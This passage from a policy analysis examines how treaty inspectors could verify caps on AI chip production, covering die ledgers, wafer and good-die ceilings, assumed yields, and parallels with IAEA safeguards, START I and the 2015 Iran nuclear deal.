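| Partly disabled but saleable | 224,200 | The same, plus the number of active cores |
| Rejected and destroyed | 236,400 | Watching the destruction |
| Lost with a scrapped wafer | 40,000 | Collecting and destroying the 500 wafers |
| Total | 800,000 | 10,000 wafer starts at 80 dies each |

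Any die without proof of destruction would count as good, so poor records would raise the fab's own total. If the fab lost track of 0.5% of the dies, that would add 4,000 to its total, less than 1% of the dies it can sell.

This design extends two existing ideas to dies that fail at wafer sort. Ansari describes a registry that would track each advanced AI chip from fabrication to destruction, and compares it to the accounting of nuclear material. Scher and colleagues would treat broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

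The IAEA's accounting works by closing a balance. For each period, an inspector takes the opening stock of nuclear material, adds what arrived and subtracts what left and what remains at the end:

Unaccounted = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero at plants that handle material as powder or liquid, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. The IAEA publishes the error it expects for each kind of plant, from about 0.2% of throughput for uranium enrichment to 1% for plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. At a plant that extracts eight tonnes of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kilograms, ten times the eight kilograms the agency treats as enough for a bomb. The agency also has to rely on cameras, seals and more frequent balances at such plants.

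The same balance works for dies, and in one respect it works better. Dies are separate objects, like the fuel rods at a power reactor, so their number can balance exactly. The closing stock is harder to count because it includes every wafer still in production. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites an industry figure of 14 to 20 weeks for production on advanced processes, which would mean 32,000 to 46,000 unfinished wafers at this fab. Miscounting 1% of them would create an error equal to 3% to 5% of a month's starts. Inspectors would do better to follow each lot from its first exposure to wafer sort than to compare monthly totals.

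Other parts of the IAEA's method don't apply to chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that many nuclear inspections use the link between radioactivity and the exact chemistry of uranium and plutonium, and that chips emit no such radiation. An inspector can use an instrument to check whether a sealed drum contains enriched uranium, but not whether a sealed box contains good dies. A maker can also change which dies count as good by loosening its specification, whereas the enrichment of a uranium sample doesn't depend on anyone's standards.

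Unlike plutonium, dies also have no agreed quantity that matters. One candidate is the threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft, which requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A 2% wafer error hides 6,400 good dies each month, which would have the computing power of about 2,000 H100s if each performed like a 910B3. Accounting at the fab is therefore far too coarse to rule out small unmonitored clusters, though it could rule out a large secret data centre.

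Small objects are also easier to smuggle. The U.S. State Department's *Definitions Annex* to START I defines continuous monitoring as inspecting the containers, launch canisters and vehicles that leave a monitored facility. This worked because a missile is too big to hide in a car. But one person can lift a carrier of 25 finished wafers, which holds about 800 good 910B dies at a 40% yield.

### Separate ceilings on wafers and good area

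With two caps, a fab has to stay under both, so only the tighter one limits it at any time. In the next table, a country may start up to 5,000 wafers for AI dies and make up to 160,000 good dies a month.

| Die yield | Wafers started | Good dies | Ceiling that limits output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5,000 | 80,000 | Wafer starts |
| 40% | 5,000 | 160,000 | Both |
| 60% | 3,333 | 160,000 | Good die area |

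The wafer ceiling stops a country with poor yields from building extra lines to fill its allowance of good dies. If the country left the agreement after its yield reached 60%, it could make 240,000 good dies a month, instead of the 480,000 it could make with the lines needed under the good-area cap alone. The disadvantage falls entirely on that country, which gets half as many good dies as a rival with the same ceilings until its yield reaches 40%.

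Two ceilings also give inspectors two sets of records to compare. Harack and colleagues argue that every verification tool is imperfect and that states often need combinations of tools that cover each other's weaknesses. Comparing these records catches a fab only if it falsifies one count without adjusting the other to match. If the fab records good dies as rejects, its declared yield falls, and if it hides wafers but declares their dies, the yield rises. But if it leaves a wafer and all its dies out of both records, the declared yield stays the same. The two counts support each other only if they come from separate sources, such as counters on the scanners and the wafer maps from sort, and not from the same factory software.

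The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set two ceilings of this kind. It limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium at its main plant for ten years, and to a stock of 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67%, for fifteen. The limits worked together because the more centrifuges a country has, the less partly enriched uranium it needs to make a bomb quickly, and vice versa. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

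The same reasoning applies to chips, since production lines and stored dies can substitute for each other after a withdrawal. But neither chip ceiling matches Iran's. The centrifuge limit applied to the machines themselves, and Iran had to move surplus centrifuges into storage that the IAEA monitored, whereas a ceiling on wafer starts restricts only how much a fab uses its machines. The uranium limit applied to everything Iran held at any moment, so Iran had to dilute the excess or send it abroad. Under a ceiling on annual good die area, a country could store its full allowance every year. A closer copy of the Iran deal would limit the number of working scanners on advanced lines and the number of dies in the die bank.

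Copying the Iran deal that closely would be harder to negotiate for chips. Iran had little immediate use for most of its enriched uranium, and the deal bound only one country's programme. Advanced chip lines make phone processors that people want to buy, and sealing surplus scanners would stop that production too. The Iran deal also relied on more than its two ceilings. Baker describes a procurement channel through which Iran needed approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports, and IAEA monitoring of the places that made centrifuges. Chip negotiators could ask for similar rules on scanners, but China's own toolmakers would make an import channel less useful every year.

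The ceilings did make a violation easy to see. When Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019, a year after the United States left the deal, the IAEA confirmed it the same day.

### Would governments accept the inspections?

The ledger of every die is the most intrusive of the three designs. Fabs already have most of the data, but inspectors would have to be present wherever wafers or dies leave the process, including the scrap bins and the laboratories that cut up failed dies. Separate ceilings require access to both the scanners and wafer sort. An assumed yield requires the least access, because inspectors could stay out of wafer sort if the parties revised the assumed figure without measuring the actual yield.

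There is some hope that governments will accept stricter inspections over time, as they have in the nuclear system. Baker reports that a newer type of IAEA agreement cut the notice for some inspections from 24 hours to two. But governments strengthened the nuclear system largely because Iraq had come close to building a bomb despite inspections, and there has been no comparable failure with chips.

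The options rank in a similar order by how much they reveal. The ledger would show inspectors SMIC's yield for every product, and separate ceilings would reveal the average. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. They propose that rival states build a data centre they can both verify, which would run agreed calculations on secret data and release only the answer. A fab could send its wafer maps there, and the other side would learn only whether the total was under the ceiling. The proposal concerns AI workloads, though, and inspectors who check the maps against real wafers would still learn the yield.

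The assumed yield would be most vulnerable to disputes over revision. The Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft acts by consensus, so the outcome would depend heavily on which figure applies when members can't agree. Keeping the old figure would favour a country with rising yields. If the figure rises automatically, say by ten points a year, a country whose yields have stalled would have to persuade the others to lower it. At a true yield of 20%, an assumption of 30% would cut its output by a third. The draft also lets the Council delegate decisions to a technical body, but each member could still veto the result. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise limits on AI training. A similar panel could propose yields, though it would depend on the fab for its data.

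A fab could also manipulate the measurement. Suppose inspectors measure the yield during one month each year, and a fab with a 40% yield ruins half of its good dies that month. At 5,000 starts, it loses 80,000 good dies. The assumed yield then falls to 20%, the allowance doubles to 10,000 starts, and the fab makes an extra 160,000 good dies in each of the next twelve months, or about 1.9 million in total. Negotiators could prevent this by measuring all year and using the highest monthly yield the fab has ever reached. START I had a similar rule for new missile types, counting each type as carrying the largest number of warheads it had carried in flight tests. The fab would object that its best month is not typical, which would be a fair objection if the yield of its process varies a lot.
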